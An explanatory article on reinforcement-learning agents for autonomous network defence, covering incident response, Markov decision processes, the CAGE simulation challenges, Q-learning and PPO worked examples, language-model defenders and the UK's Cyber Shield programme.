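# Reinforcement-learning agents for cyber defence: proposed uses, benefits and the risks of autonomous network control

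## Network defence and reinforcement learning in outline

Autonomous cyber defence is the protection of a computer network by software that chooses and carries out defensive actions without a human ordering each one. The leading way to build such software is reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning whose best-known successes are in games. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. At each step, the trained program, or defence agent, receives information about the network and picks an action, such as isolating a machine, restoring one or doing nothing. Researchers have proposed such agents for responding to intrusions, changing a network's configuration, avoiding radio jamming and limiting denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic until legitimate users cannot reach it.

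### What defenders do

The machines on a network, from laptops to servers, are its hosts. Administrators usually divide them among subnets, sections with controlled connections between them, so that someone who breaks into one cannot move directly into the next. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 papers on reinforcement learning in security, describes a practice network used in much of this research. It has 13 hosts in three subnets: five user machines, four hosts in an enterprise subnet (one of them the defender's own) and four in an operational subnet, which contains the critical server. The attacker tries to reach that server, compromising (gaining control of) hosts along the way, and the defender tries to prevent this.

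Official guidance in the United States separates detecting an attack from responding to it. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an event as any observable occurrence on a computer system, such as a login, a software update or a request to a website. An incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, harms or is about to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems. Detection means finding the few events that are incidents. Monitoring software does the initial filtering by comparing activity with known attack patterns or a record of normal behaviour, and raises an alert when something looks wrong.

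Many alerts are false alarms set off by harmless activity. Software that looks for unusual activity can catch attacks nobody has catalogued, but *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) points out that it also tends to flag a lot of innocent traffic. Human analysts then have to go through the results. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) says that accurate detection is often the hardest part of incident response. One mistake it says to rule out is treating an administrator who is updating software remotely as an intruder.

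Response starts when someone decides that the alert is real. The first step is containment, which keeps the incident from spreading. In the simplest form, the defender isolates the host by cutting its connections or moving it to a quarantined part of the network. The next step, eradication, is to delete malware, disable stolen accounts and fix the weakness that let the attacker in. Recovery then puts the host back into service, often by restoring it from a clean backup or rebuilding it from scratch.

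All of these actions disrupt someone's work. The owner of an isolated laptop cannot work, and a server is unavailable while it is being restored. This disruption is the availability cost of a defensive action, and acting on a false alarm causes it for no benefit. CISA therefore tells agencies to consider the effect on their operations and services before choosing how to contain an incident, and Nelson and colleagues want defenders to consider the disruption from recovery work when deciding when to begin it. Waiting also carries a risk. A defender who leaves an attacker connected in order to watch may learn how the attacker got in, but the attacker may use the time to take over more systems.

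Some responses are already automatic. Nelson and colleagues suggest configuring security products to quarantine malware or move a compromised machine to an isolated network, with staff still able to choose containment actions by hand. Such automation usually follows rules written in advance. It is harder to write rules for choosing between responses when it is unclear what has happened, and artificial intelligence has so far helped less with such choices. A joint study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Alan Turing Institute found five times as many applications to detection as to response in the research literature. The study opens with HermeticWiper, a program that Russia released into Ukrainian networks on the eve of the 2022 invasion and that left computers unable to start. Engineers analysed it and published how to recognise it within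 hours, but it was still disabling machines at least a month later.

### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning borrows from early twentieth-century psychology, which found that animals repeat rewarded behaviour. CSET describes a standard beginner's exercise that uses a simulated cart with a pole standing on it. At each step the agent receives an observation (the position and velocity of the cart and pole) and takes an action (push left or push right). The simulator works out the result and returns the next observation and a reward, which is a number that scores how well the agent is doing. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy, and one complete run from a fresh start is called an episode.

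At first the policy is close to random. Over many episodes, a training algorithm adjusts it so that actions that tended to precede high total reward become more likely. Nobody labels the correct action at each step, so the agent has to try actions whose value is still unknown. In network defence, these include disconnecting healthy servers, which is a good reason to train in a simulator.

The formal model behind this is the Markov decision process. McFadden and colleagues define it by five items, (S, A, R, T, γ):

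- S is the set of states. For a network, a state would record everything relevant, including which hosts the attacker controls.
- A is the set of actions.
- R is the reward function, which gives a number R(s, a) for taking action a in state s.
- T is the transition function. For each state and action it gives the probabilities of the possible next states.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a later reward counts today.

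The agent looks for a policy that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. Only the immediate reward matters when γ is near 0, but later rewards count almost as much when γ is near 1, so the best action can be one with a poor immediate reward.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. This is nearly true of Go, where the player also sees the whole board. A network defender cannot see the whole state of the network. Suppose that nothing has happened in one network, while in another an attacker stole an administrator's password yesterday and is waiting to use it. If neither network is raising alerts, the defender observes the same thing in both, even though their futures differ and they require different actions.

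A partially observable Markov decision process models such cases by adding a set of possible observations, O, and an observation function, Ω, that maps each state to what the agent receives. In many treatments Ω gives probabilities, since the same intrusion may or may not set off an alert. The true state may still obey the Markov assumption, but the agent can no longer assume that the latest observation is enough to act on. In the password example, the useful clue might be an odd login the day before, so the agent needs either some memory of past observations or a running estimate of the hidden state. McFadden and colleagues place most security tasks in this class because attackers hold stolen credentials and concealed footholds that the defender's sensors do not report. They add that attackers change their methods, so the transition function an agent learned in training may no longer hold,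 a problem that memory alone does not solve.

A small example shows how discounting and uncertainty combine. An alert has come from one host. Isolating the host brings a penalty of 1 now, whether or not it is compromised. Leaving it connected brings a penalty of 10 three steps later if it is compromised, and none if it is healthy. With γ = 0.9, the later penalty has a present value of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. If p is the probability that the host is compromised, the expected penalty for waiting is 7.29p. This is greater than 1 when p exceeds about 14%, so isolation is the better choice even if six out of seven such alerts are false.

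That result depends heavily on numbers the designer chose. The threshold falls to about 10% at γ = 0.99, the value used in *Ask the Expert* (2026), an experiment on the 13-host type of network with 100-step episodes. It rises to 80% at γ = 0.5. If the host is a busy server and the penalty for isolating it is 5 instead of 1, the agent should wait until compromise is about 69% likely, even at γ = 0.9. The example also omits the option of investigating first, which real defenders usually have. Instead of doing this calculation, a trained agent follows a learned policy that leads to roughly the same decisions, provided that the simulator's attacks, alerts and penalties resemble the real ones.

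### Two kinds of "AI agent"

The term "AI agent" now more often means a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, with access to tools. The agents in most research on autonomous cyber defence are much smaller. CSET examined the winner of the second CAGE Challenge, a public contest in simulated network defence, and counted 20,938 adjustable numbers (parameters) across all its neural networks, at a time when the largest AI models were approaching a trillion. The biggest of these networks takes in 62 numbers describing the hosts and scores 36 possible actions. It cannot read a log file or explain a decision, and it knows nothing about computers beyond what it learned from rewards in one simulator. A language-model agent has general knowledge from a vast body of text. It can take a description of the network in words and give reasons for its choice, but it needs far more computation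 for each decision. The two kinds can also work together. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) put both into the fourth CAGE Challenge, where several defence agents share one network, while *Ask the Expert* trains a small network and occasionally consults a language model during training.

### From the Cyber Grand Challenge to the first simulators

Autonomous cyber defence was tested in public before learning agents played much part in it. On 4 August 2016 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. More than 100 teams had entered and seven reached the final. According to DARPA's *CGC* page, their machines spent nearly twelve hours finding and repairing flaws in unfamiliar software with no human help. The score depended on protecting hosts, finding weaknesses and keeping the software working. DARPA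 (2016) confirmed Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, as the winner.

CSET notes that machine learning was almost completely absent from the Cyber Grand Challenge, held in the same year that the reinforcement-learning program AlphaGo beat the world's best at Go. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018), by ForAllSecure's chief executive, credits fuzzing with 67% of the bugs that Mayhem found and symbolic execution with the other 33%. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until one makes it crash, while symbolic execution works out mathematically what input would drive a program down a given path. Mayhem also had to decide whether to install each patch. If a patch added more than 5% overhead to the program, leaving the bug in place could score better, unless the machine's owners thought that somebody was attacking it. This is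 the same kind of trade-off as the isolation problem, and Mayhem handled it with rules written by people.

Military planners wanted agents that could keep defending a network after an attack had begun. NATO set up a research group on the subject in 2016, which held a workshop in Prague in October 2017. The participants were thinking of vehicles and drones that have no security expert on board, whose radio links an enemy might jam, and which could face malware that acts faster than people can. Kott and colleagues, who wrote up the discussions, list the actions such an agent might take, from restricting traffic to shutting a computer down or restoring its last good state, and ask how to keep the agent from doing damage itself. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018) sets out the group's later design, which was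 revised in 2019, and acknowledges that an agent may "break" the friendly computer it is defending. The agent's developers would have to weigh that risk against the destruction an enemy might cause if the agent did nothing. The group had not settled on one way for agents to learn. Its examples include reasoning from similar past cases and using a neural network to predict the reward for the next action.

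Researchers lacked simulated networks in which to train agents. According to CSET, an undergraduate's thesis project was still among the most advanced reinforcement-learning tools for security available online in 2020. In 2021 Microsoft released a training simulator, or "cyber gym", mainly for attack, and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group released CybORG, designed for defence. The US National Security Agency and the research organisation MITRE developed a third but did not release it publicly. These simulators model the network and handle the scoring but leave the choice of learning method open, so a machine-learning specialist can train a defence agent without first building a network model. CybORG became the basis of the CAGE Challenges, which began in August 2021 and had competing teams defend the same network under the same scoring system.

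## The arguments for using learning agents

Researchers and military planners give six main reasons for training defence agents. Machines react faster than people, skilled staff are scarce, and defensive actions have delayed effects. An agent can also learn without a written model of the attacker and adapt to new attacks, and reinforcement learning has already beaten people at hard games. Speed and scarce staff are reasons for any kind of automation, including simple rules. The other four are reasons to use learning in particular, and all four depend on how good the simulator is.

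### Speed and scarce staff

CSET argues that detecting an attack helps little unless someone acts before the attacker succeeds. Some attacks take months, but one like HermeticWiper can cripple an organisation before an analyst has opened the alert. A trained policy can choose actions quickly, and the winner of the second CAGE Challenge took 0.97 milliseconds on average when CSET timed it. In July 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made a newer version of the argument, warning that AI lets attackers do in minutes what once took weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*.

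HermeticWiper is a weaker example than it seems, because in the attacks that still succeeded a month later, the delay was probably in getting a known protection onto the machines. An up-to-date virus scanner might have helped as much as a learning agent. CSET accepts that response time is not always the bottleneck, because stealing large files takes a while and attackers may go slowly on purpose to avoid detection. An agent also loses its speed advantage if a person has to approve every action. Some actions are themselves slow. In the fourth CAGE Challenge (CAGE 4), restoring a host takes an agent five steps, however quickly it decides to do so.

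A fast response also does not require learning. Existing rule-based automation, which Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) call playbooks in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, can isolate or rebuild a machine without human intervention. A learned policy is worth using only if it chooses better responses than a playbook does.

One argument for learning agents is the shortage of skilled security staff. CSET cites an estimate that the United States had 700,000 cybersecurity jobs to fill in 2022, and a British survey in which half of all businesses lacked basic security skills. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes defenders who cannot keep up with the volume of attacks. But building the agents also takes skilled people, and few know both security and machine learning. DARPA's CASTLE programme uses separate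 contractors to develop the agents and their training environments. A supplier could spread the cost of development over many customers, but only if the same agent worked on many networks, and so far agents have done badly at that.

The military case is stronger because the vehicles and drones that Kott and colleagues have in mind are cut off, so without some kind of automatic response there would be no response to an attack.

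### Delayed effects

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise total reward, so it suits decisions such as restoring a server, where disruption now may prevent a worse loss later. A playbook can also include such steps, but its author has to work out in advance when the disruption is justified.

The difficulty is learning which action deserves the credit. The agent receives one number per step for the whole network, and a good score may reflect something it did twenty steps earlier. *Ask the Expert* calls this signal "dense but tactically weak", meaning that it arrives often but reveals little about whether a particular action was sensible. This prolongs early training, when the agent is as likely to pick a harmful action as a helpful one, according to Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) in *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*.

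### Learning without a model of the attacker, and adapting to new ones

Most defence agents use "model-free" learning methods, which need many examples of actions and their results but not the transition function. Tholl and colleagues contrast these with conventional detection software, which learns from large labelled datasets that people must update whenever attackers change their behaviour.

Oesch and colleagues say a learning agent needs thousands to millions of practice rounds, each from a known starting state. Nobody can reset a working company network that often, so the agent practises in a simulator. Whoever writes the simulator has to decide how attackers behave, so this approach still requires a model of the attacker, but in the simulator rather than in the agent.

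These assumptions are unusually easy to see in CAGE 4. Its standard attacker picks moves from a table of probabilities. After taking full control of a host on a subnet it has not yet scanned, it spends half its moves looking for more hosts and splits the rest equally between two kinds of sabotage. Rice and colleagues wrote a more destructive version that spends 95% of its moves in that situation on sabotage, gains control faster and keeps returning to hosts it already holds. They tested it against KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two trained defenders that researchers most often use for comparison. Scores in CAGE 4 are penalties, so closer to zero is better. KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL's from −136 to −843. An attacker that does more damage per host would lower any defender's score, so these drops do not measure poor adaptation alone, but they do show that a defender's score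 against one scripted attacker is a poor guide to its score against another.

Kott and colleagues want agents that keep learning in the field, because enemy malware keeps changing. But most policies are fixed after training. Oesch and colleagues find it hard to see how current methods could keep up without continuous retraining, either on the real network or on a copy. A neural network also usually has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so adding a few laptops or one defensive action can require retraining from scratch.

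### Success in games

Reinforcement learning reached expert level at Atari games, then Go, then the video games StarCraft and Dota 2. Proponents see cyber defence as similar to these games because an attacker and a defender take turns, the number of possible situations is enormous, and the result depends on long sequences of moves. The number of choices does not seem to be a barrier in itself. According to CSET, the Dota 2 agent could handle about 80,000 actions and 16,000 observations, while the second CAGE Challenge offered 158 actions and 62 observations.

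Go and chess are poor precedents for network defence, because both players see the whole board and the rules are easy to program. StarCraft and Dota 2 are better ones, since each player sees only part of the map, but the agent still trains on the game it will later play. A network simulator only approximates the network. Oesch and colleagues add that cybersecurity is not a single game. Networks differ, organisations want different things and attackers look for ways to change the rules. The successes in games therefore show what reinforcement learning can do with a great deal of computing (the Dota 2 simulation ran for ten months) and a faithful simulator, which network defenders do not yet have.

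### Playbooks and control theory

A playbook needs no training and its owner can read it, but it covers only the situations its author foresaw. It is unclear how much better a learned policy chooses. As a control, Rice and colleagues tested a hand-written rule for restoring hosts in CAGE 4. By KEEP's own criterion, 65.2% of the rule's restorations were justified, compared with 45.6% of KEEP's. The rule still scored 333 points worse than KEEP when it sent orders to agents that were busy. The simulator discards such orders and deducts a point for each, which accounted for nearly all of the gap. Once the rule waited for agents to be free, the researchers could not distinguish its score from KEEP's.

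That is one rule on one benchmark, so it does not show that playbooks are generally as good as learning agents. But it weakens any claim that a high CAGE 4 score shows the value of learning. A playbook is also fixed, while the outcome of training depends partly on chance. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch three times with a repaired version of its published code, and the results ranged from −190 to −317.

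Control-theoretic methods start from an explicit model of how attacks spread and how often they set off alerts. After each observation, the software updates the probability that each host is compromised, then chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. This can produce a simple rule, such as "isolate the host once the chance of compromise passes 14%". Engineers can inspect the model's assumptions and sometimes prove that the rule is the best one for that model.

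The drawback of modelling every possible network state is the number of states. If each of 13 hosts can be clean, partly compromised or fully compromised, the network has 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, possible states, and every extra host triples the number. Reinforcement learning avoids listing them all by sampling situations, but the samples come from a simulator that contains much the same assumptions, so the two approaches are more similar than the phrase "learning without a model" suggests. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) draws on both and adds a language model, which is trained on past incident logs paired with response plans and then generates several candidate actions from new logs.

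### Language models against trained policies

Language models need no simulator to get started. Two experiments have compared them directly with trained policies, with opposite results.

*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* compares five agents running on OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model with a version of KEEP that the researchers trained themselves, both defending the CAGE 4 network. Averaged over several kinds of attacker, the KEEP team scored −493 and the language-model team −2,547. A run took 45.2 seconds with KEEP and 4,704.6 seconds with the language models, about 104 times as long. Each test was only two episodes of 500 steps, but the gap in score is far too wide for the small sample to explain.

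The language models had some handicaps. The researchers deliberately did not tell them how the simulator kept score, and the prompt warned that restoring a host disrupts its users, which may be why the agent whose choices they examined avoided doing it. The same agent, running on a different OpenAI model, sometimes misread messages from its teammates. The language models' slowness is also less of a problem than the ratio suggests. The whole team took 4,705 seconds over 1,000 steps, or under five seconds a step, and intrusions typically take minutes to move between hosts. That may be quick enough for responding to an intrusion, but it is far too slow for a radio that has to change channel many times a second.

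Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, found the reverse in Cyberwheel, a simulator from Oak Ridge. Their two-level defender had a planner, which chose a subnet to protect for the next five steps, and an executor, which could place a decoy there, isolate a host or do nothing. They trained a new planner and executor for each of three network sizes. They then replaced both with Llama-3.3-70B, a general-purpose language model, without training it for the task. The table gives the percentage of steps in which the attacker gained a new foothold or carried out its final act of sabotage.

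| Hosts | Trained policies: footholds | Trained policies: sabotage | Llama: footholds | Llama: sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5.32% | 1.22% | 1.15% | 0.10% |
| 100 | 14.88% | 5.10% | 1.40% | 0.05% |
| 1,010 | 17.95% | 15.20% | 1.00% | 0.00% |

Most of the benefit came from letting the language model choose the actions. When Llama was used only as the planner, the foothold rate on the largest network was 11.75%. A 70-billion-parameter model adapted for cybersecurity reached only 14.45% on that network, even when it both planned and chose the actions, so size and specialist knowledge did not guarantee a good result.

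A serious gap in these results is that Doppalapudi and colleagues report how far the attacker got but not how many healthy hosts each defender isolated. A defender that disconnected everything would look excellent in this table. The simulator did penalise needless isolation, but the paper gives no total rewards, so the loss of availability is unknown. All the runs also used the same random seed, and the researchers did not try to match the two kinds of defender for computing effort.

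The two experiments therefore do not clearly contradict each other. CAGE 4 penalises lost service heavily and offers more kinds of action, and the language model in its main comparison was much weaker. Every language model in either experiment is well behind the best of late 2026, so the poor CAGE 4 score in particular is not a reliable indication of what such a model could do now. Cost is harder to judge, because neither paper gives a price per decision. Doppalapudi and colleagues ran their models on an H100, a data-centre chip, while a small trained policy will run on almost any hardware, a difference that could decide which to use on a drone with no connection.

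Language models also need software to check their output before it affects the network. Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026), in *PocketAgents*, built software that accepts only correctly formatted requests for actions on an approved list. In 18 trials on a small test network, the agents contained the attack 13 times. In four of the five failures, the software rejected a badly formatted report, and in the fifth the agent chose to do nothing.

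Some researchers use a language model as a teacher instead. Tholl and colleagues had one recommend actions during training, made the agent's other choices less likely, and gradually removed the guidance. The agent earned more than twice the reward early on and reached a good policy about 4,500 episodes sooner. In *Ask the Expert*, the language model influences training only through small bonuses for following its advice. The resulting agents outscored ordinarily trained agents in all four tests on the first two CAGE Challenges, by 1.8 to 18 points. The researchers discard the language model after training because they consider it too slow and too hard to trust on a live network. This keeps the finished agent small, but training still requires a simulator.

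### Who proposes such systems, and what is in use

NATO's reference architecture, by Kott and colleagues, is an early design for an autonomous cyber-defence agent. It divides the agent's work into sensing, planning, acting, cooperating with other agents and learning. The agent may delete or quarantine software only on its host computer, and a remote controller should be able to direct or change the agent whenever communications allow. The design predates today's language models and does not depend on reinforcement learning.

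The UK plans to build a Cyber Shield for the whole country. Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, announced a blueprint in May 2026, with the system due to be operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. The NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, published more detail in July. "Red" agents would search for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend against attacks, starting in government and critical industries. The agents would first find vulnerabilities and threats and only later move towards fixing them automatically, according to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*.

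Cyber Shield relies on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which are mainly language models. The NCSC listed six requirements, including explainable agents, secure sharing between organisations and automatic blocking of malicious domains. Small policies trained by reinforcement learning for one network are not on the list, but they are not ruled out.

Most of the doubters quoted in Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* work for security companies with products to sell, but their objections are reasonable. One is that old equipment and slow patching will keep many organisations from defending themselves at machine speed, however capable the agents are. Michael Jepson of the security firm CybaVerse argues that most victims fall to weak passwords and bad configuration rather than sophisticated AI-driven attacks. A fast agent might still contain an intruder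 who got in with a weak password, but fixing the password would be cheaper. The NCSC itself expects "significant delivery challenges".

*Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2023), the Turing Institute's edition of the CSET study by Lohn, Knack and colleagues, found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use. Playbooks now isolate and rebuild machines without anyone's approval, so the finding is out of date for autonomous defence in general, but it still seems to hold for reinforcement learning. In November 2026 Rice and colleagues knew of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning, though an armed force or a company could be using one without announcing it. The evidence that such a defender could work came almost entirely from simulators and small test networks. The NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026), a chapter of its annual review, describes a programme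 "to build" agents for detection, analysis and response, so Cyber Shield is not yet a working national defence either.

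## What the agent sees, what it can do and how it is trained

The second CAGE Challenge (CAGE 2), released in April 2022, is one of the most widely used training tasks for defence agents. A single agent defends the usual 13-host network. In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) rewrote the task as MiniCAGE, a stripped-down version that runs about 950 times faster when one processor handles 100 copies at once. They also found bugs in the original, such as break-ins that brought no penalty and attacks on certain hosts that rarely showed up in the agent's observation.

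To check that the two versions match, Emerson and colleagues ran three scripted defenders against two scripted attackers in each, and the scores agreed almost perfectly. The test did not include trained agents, which are more likely than scripts to find and exploit a small difference between the versions.

### Observations and actions

In CAGE 2, the raw observation is a list of the processes, network connections and files on each host. Nyberg and Johnson (2024) report in *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response* that every earlier study they knew of used a simplified version instead. A small program called a wrapper reduces the list to four bits per host, or 52 bits in total. Two bits describe recent activity: 00 means none, 10 a scan and 11 an exploit (an attempt to break in through a software flaw). The other two describe the attacker's access: 00 means none, 01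 user-level access, 11 privileged access (full control of the machine) and 10 an unknown level.

The wrapper infers these bits from clues such as open connections, so they can be wrong. In MiniCAGE, an exploit also has a 5% chance of not appearing in the next observation.

MiniCAGE adds two numbers per host, which brings the observation to 78 values. The first is a scan value, set to 2 if the attacker is scanning the host now, 1 if it did so earlier and 0 otherwise. The second is the number of decoys still available on that host. The scan value gives the agent a little memory, which a simple policy network otherwise lacks. CSET describes how AlphaGo's developers handled the same problem by feeding in the last eight board positions, but doing that here would multiply the size of an observation that is already large for a real computer network.

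The agent has six kinds of action:

- **Sleep** does nothing.
- **Monitor** looks over the whole network.
- **Analyse** inspects one host closely and can reveal privileged access.
- **Decoy** starts a fake service on a host, which the attacker wastes time trying to exploit.
- **Remove** expels an attacker who has only user-level access to a host.
- **Restore** returns a host to a clean state, whatever access the attacker has, but interrupts its service.

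In the original challenge, the agent can aim 11 commands (analyse, remove, restore and eight types of decoy) at any of 13 hosts. Sleep and monitor need no target, so there are 2 + (11 × 13) = 145 actions in total. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, by the organisers, Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), reports the same figure. MiniCAGE has no separate monitor action and only one decoy action per host, which places the strongest decoy available, so McFadden and colleagues count 1 + (4 × 13) = 53 actions.

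CSET gives different figures for CAGE 2, 62 observations and 158 actions. The 62 may describe the winning agent's network rather than the challenge, and one extra command per host would produce 158 actions. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) attributes the original 52 bits and 145 actions to MiniCAGE as well, although *CybORG++*, which Bates co-wrote, describes changes to both.

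The defender faces one of two scripted attackers. B-line already knows the network layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server, while Meander explores and tries to take over every host in one subnet before moving to the next. Both start with privileged access to one user machine, and the defender can never remove that access. From there the attacker finds other hosts, scans their services, exploits one to gain user-level access and then escalates to privileged access. After escalating on the operational server, it can disrupt the network's work.

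### One step, from alert to reward

Suppose the attacker has privileged access to its starting machine and one other user machine, and has just exploited a server in the enterprise subnet. The server's four bits are now 1101, which means an exploit with user-level access.

Remove has no direct penalty, but the simulator carries out the attacker's move first. If the attacker escalates during this step, which always works, Remove comes too late. The agent then loses 1 point for the server and 0.1 for the second user machine (the starting machine does not count), so its reward is −1.1. Restore clears the server whether or not the attacker escalates, but it has a penalty of 1. Adding the 0.1 lost for the user machine again gives a reward of −1.1.

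The rewards differ from the next step onwards. After a failed Remove, the agent keeps losing 1.1 points per step, and the attacker can go on to the operational server, where each successful disruption subtracts another 10. After Restore, the loss drops to 0.1 per step unless the attacker breaks in again. But if the attacker had not escalated, Remove would have worked and the agent would have lost only 0.1. Which action is better depends on how often attackers escalate immediately, and the agent learns this by trying both many times.

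### Q-learning

Many of the training methods that Palmer, Parry and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, survey build on Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989. The agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total discounted reward it will get if it takes action a in situation s and chooses the best actions afterwards. After each step it updates that estimate:

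Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action a′ available in s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The part in square brackets is the error, the difference between the new evidence and the old estimate. In practice s is the defence agent's observation, because the agent does not see the true state.

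In the exploited server example, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, suppose the agent estimates −6 for Restore and −5 for Remove, so it prefers Remove. It tries Restore anyway, receives a reward of −1.1 and reaches a situation where the best action has an estimate of −3. This outcome is worth −1.1 + (0.99 × −3) = −4.07, which is 1.93 higher than the estimate of −6. The agent raises its estimate for Restore by a tenth of that difference, to about −5.81.

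On another occasion, the agent tries Remove and fails. It also receives −1.1, but the best estimate in the next situation is only −5.5 because the attacker now controls the server. The new evidence is −1.1 + (0.99 × −5.5) = −6.545, so the estimate for Remove falls from −5 to about −5.15. If the attacker nearly always escalates at once, repeated updates will make Restore the preferred action, even though the immediate reward was the same.

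A table of such estimates would be far too big. With three kinds of activity and four levels of access, each host has 12 possible readings, so 13 hosts have 12¹³ possible combinations, or about 107 trillion. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that can estimate values for observations it has never seen. In their MiniCAGE experiments, Bates and colleagues stored the latest 200,000 steps and trained the DQN on batches of 32 drawn from them. To explore, the DQN chose all its actions at random at first, but only 0.5% of them by the end.

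### Proximal policy optimisation

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017, is probably the most common method for training defence agents. It adjusts the policy directly. The policy gives each action a probability, and PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the others. A second network, the critic, supplies the expectation by estimating the total reward to come from each observation. The training algorithm tries to maximise this "clipped" objective:

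L = E[min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)]

- A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the critic expected.
- ρ (rho) is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data.
- ε (epsilon) sets how much change the objective rewards. McFadden and colleagues use 0.2 in MiniCAGE.
- clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) keeps ρ within limits, here 0.8 and 1.2.
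- min takes the smaller of the two products, and E averages the result over all the steps in the data.

Suppose the old policy chose Restore with probability 0.10 and the advantage was 2. Raising the probability to 0.12 makes ρ equal to 1.2 and the objective 2.4. At 0.15 the unclipped product is 1.5 × 2 = 3, but the clipped product is still 2.4 and the objective is the smaller of the two, so going past 0.12 doesn't increase it. With an advantage of −2, lowering the probability increases the objective only down to 0.08. But if other updates have raised the probability of that bad action to 0.15, the objective is the unclipped −3, and lowering the probability still increases it.

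Clipping matters because the training data are noisy. An attacker may happen to make a harmless move just after the agent makes a bad one, and without a limit on each update, a few lucky episodes could change the policy drastically.

In MiniCAGE, McFadden and colleagues collect 2,048 steps, train on them six times in batches of 64, then discard them and collect more with the updated policy. Bates and colleagues train for 2.5 million steps, or 25,000 episodes. CSET timed the original CybORG simulator at 3.15 milliseconds per step, so the simulation alone would take more than two hours for one such run. Bates and colleagues repeat each experiment 25 times because results vary between runs, which makes a faster simulator more useful.

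### What the simulators leave out

In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) draw on a workshop with 25 specialists. They consider it harder to turn network defence into a suitable learning problem than to choose between algorithms such as PPO and DQN, and they do not think that choice holds the field back. A workstation's disk can hold a terabyte of data, but the CAGE 2 environment represents the whole machine with four bits. Some simplification is unavoidable, and each simulator leaves out different things.

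| Simulator | What it represents | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CybORG, in CAGE 2 | Processes, ports, files and access levels on 13 hosts | False alarms from ordinary users in the scored runs; real operating systems in the public release |
| Yawning Titan (UK) | A graph of nodes, each with a vulnerability score and a compromised flag | Software, passwords and individual services |
| CyberBattleSim (Microsoft) | Hosts with vulnerabilities that an attacker exploits to spread | A trainable defender in the first version; patching of services |
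| FARLAND (US) | A software-defined network with attackers and ordinary users | Little by design, but it is not public |

The CAGE 2 scenario includes staff whose harmless activity sets off alerts, but Nyberg and Johnson point out that the official evaluation left them out. This is a serious omission because it makes a high score weak evidence of how well an agent handles false alarms. CybORG's developers planned an emulator that would run the same scenarios on virtual machines, but they never released it and have stopped work on it.

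Yawning Titan is even more abstract. *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which an attack has strength 100s²/(s + 1 − v), where s is the attacker's skill and v is the node's vulnerability, both between 0 and 1. The attack succeeds if its strength exceeds a random threshold. With s and v both at 0.5, the strength is 25. One defensive action lowers v by 0.2, which cuts the strength to about 21. The defender also sees exactly which nodes the attacker holds, so this version tests how well it chooses a response but not how well it acts on uncertain alerts.

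Microsoft deliberately kept CyberBattleSim simple to prevent attack agents trained in it from being used on real systems. Other researchers later added a trainable defender, but Palmer and colleagues report a warning that the defender's policies have limited practical use because it can shut down or reboot a service but not patch one. FARLAND's designers aimed for realism instead, and included an emulator for checking policies.

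The later CAGE Challenges cover more situations. The third has 18 drones that relay soldiers' messages over limited bandwidth, and the fourth divides a military network into zones with a separate defence agent for each. The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), the defence research partnership that organises the challenges, calls the simulation "high-fidelity" in *CAGE Challenge 4*. Nyberg and Johnson find CAGE 2 "slightly oversimplified", which seems closer to the truth, at least for that challenge.

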